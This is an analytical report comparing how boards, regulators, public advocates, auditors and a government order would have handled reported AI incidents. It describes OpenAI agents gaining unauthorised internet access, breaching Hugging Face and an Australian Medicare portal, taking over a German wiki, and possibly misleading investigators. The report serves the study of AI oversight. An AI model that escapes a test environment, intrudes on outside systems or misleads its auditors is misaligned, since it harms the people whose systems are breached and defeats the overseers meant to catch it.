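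A yearly visit would probably have missed the early warnings too. If it fell on a random day, the chance of its falling in the 46 days between 26 May, when agents clearly had unauthorised internet access, and 11 July would have been

46 ÷ 365 ≈ 13%.

Evaluators embedded in the company would have been there throughout, though they might have misread the signs as OpenAI's staff did.

METR's investigation shows some of what an invited outsider can see after an incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They first received about 285 records of individual agents' work. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them a fuller set of about 1,300, and they substantially revised their findings. Providing the fuller set counts in OpenAI's favour, but the revision suggests that a single short visit can give a misleading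 picture.

The terms were still restrictive. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the report noted every removal important to its conclusions. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also acknowledged making some drafting choices partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

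The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing another attack. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether such plans address the root causes. A public advocate or a court could insist on an answer.

### The arrangements side by side

In the table, D marks entries based on a published record, law or agreement, and I marks inferences about what would have happened. The last row shows the Commerce Department's order for comparison.

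| Arrangement | Whom it covers | How it would have learned | What it could have ordered | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder board | Outsiders everywhere, if the company's mission is as broad as OpenAI's (D) | Reports from management (I) | A halt to a release at OpenAI (D); a halt to internal tests (I) | Medicare: mid-August. Hugging Face: about 20 July, after the attack (I) |
| Attorney general | Mainly the state's residents (D) | OpenAI's disclosures and a subpoena (D) | Nothing alone; a judge could order changes and penalties (D) | Lawsuit 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure (D) |
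| Government director | Mainly residents of the appointing country (I) | Board papers (I) | Nothing alone, unless the law added a veto (I) | The same dates as other directors (I) |
| Public advocate | Whomever the statute names, possibly including foreigners (I) | Compulsory notices and its own inquiries (I) | Nothing alone; a regulator or judge could order a halt (I) | Medicare: mid-August. Hugging Face: perhaps 5 July, before the attack (I) |
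| Outside auditor | The public, through a published report (D) | Company records, by invitation in METR's case (D) | Nothing (D) | METR's report came 44 days after the attack ended (D) |
| Commerce Department | The United States' security interests (D) | A report of a way around the safeguards, as Anthropic understood it (D) | Withdrawal of Fable 5 from foreigners (D) | Three days after release (D) |

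The Commerce Department was by far the fastest, and only it could order a withdrawal without a judge, a regulator or a majority of directors. The other arrangements would have needed a similar emergency power to match it. But the department gave the people affected no hearing and the company few reasons.

### Foreigners depended on their own governments

The Fable 5 order singled out foreigners, and the Medicare breach happened to a foreign government. In both cases the people affected had to rely on their own politicians. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could not reverse the Fable 5 cut-off, but he said that it had hit British customers as well as American ones and had raised the question of technological sovereignty.

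Australia achieved more. Its parliament publicly questioned Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, after the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A senator's request also led the government to release the emails. The testimony and emails are the best public records of the incident, and they came through parliament, which is not one of the five arrangements. But parliament had influence partly because OpenAI wants to do business in a rich country, and a poor country with few paying customers might have received only an email.

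Australian officials did not always want openness either. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". He may reasonably have wanted time to secure the portal. But a government embarrassed by an intrusion shares the developer's interest in announcing it quietly, so an Australian advocate would sometimes have to challenge both the government and the developer.

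### Internal models and the cost of delay

Most proposals for a public representative focus on a model's release, but both intrusions came from OpenAI's training and testing, mainly through models that the public could not use. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered them. OpenAI ran the Hugging Face tests with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. An internal test can therefore be more dangerous than the released product if the model can escape.

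Faster reporting would have solved only part of the Medicare problem. Suppose the law had given OpenAI three days to notify a victim after discovering an intrusion. The 29 days would have become 3, and the whole delay would have fallen from 88 days to 62. If OpenAI had instead noticed the intrusion within a day but reported it just as slowly, the delay would have been 35 days. With both improvements it would have been

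1 + 3 + 5 = 9 days.

A representative who wanted to protect Australians should therefore have cared more about how OpenAI monitored its agents than about its reporting deadline. The calculation uses 12 August as the date of discovery, though OpenAI may have known somewhat earlier.

A reporting duty would also need to define an incident. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes an OpenAI statement that the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training and testing. Kwon told the Sydney hearing that the company would welcome mandatory reporting. A good rule would include failed attempts and intrusions that did little damage, since the May warnings at OpenAI also looked minor.

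### Where hindsight misleads

The alarm of 27 June looks decisive now because of what happened two weeks later, but the staff on call did not know that would happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) accurately describes OpenAI as having missed several warnings, but it does not establish how many similar alarms came to nothing.

Suppose OpenAI had 500 alarms like this a year, and two of them came before a serious break-in. If it stopped work for two days after every alarm, at a cost of $1 million a day, it would spend

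500 × 2 × $1 million = $1 billion,

or $500 million for each break-in prevented. If staff could safely dismiss 95 percent of the alarms within half an hour, they would stop work only 25 times, at a cost of $25 million per break-in. (All of these figures are invented.) A representative who demanded a halt after every alarm would soon lose the company's attention, and probably the regulator's.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule might not have helped on 27 June, because staff found the source of the activity but misjudged what it meant and thought it could continue.

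OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to recognise the behaviour involved during its investigation, which made this attack easier to catch than a new one.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the suspension of Fable 5. If hackers did little with similar models afterwards, the government could say the order had worked, and Anthropic could say there had never been much danger.

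Any comparison based on these four events also leaves out the incidents that stayed secret. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them.
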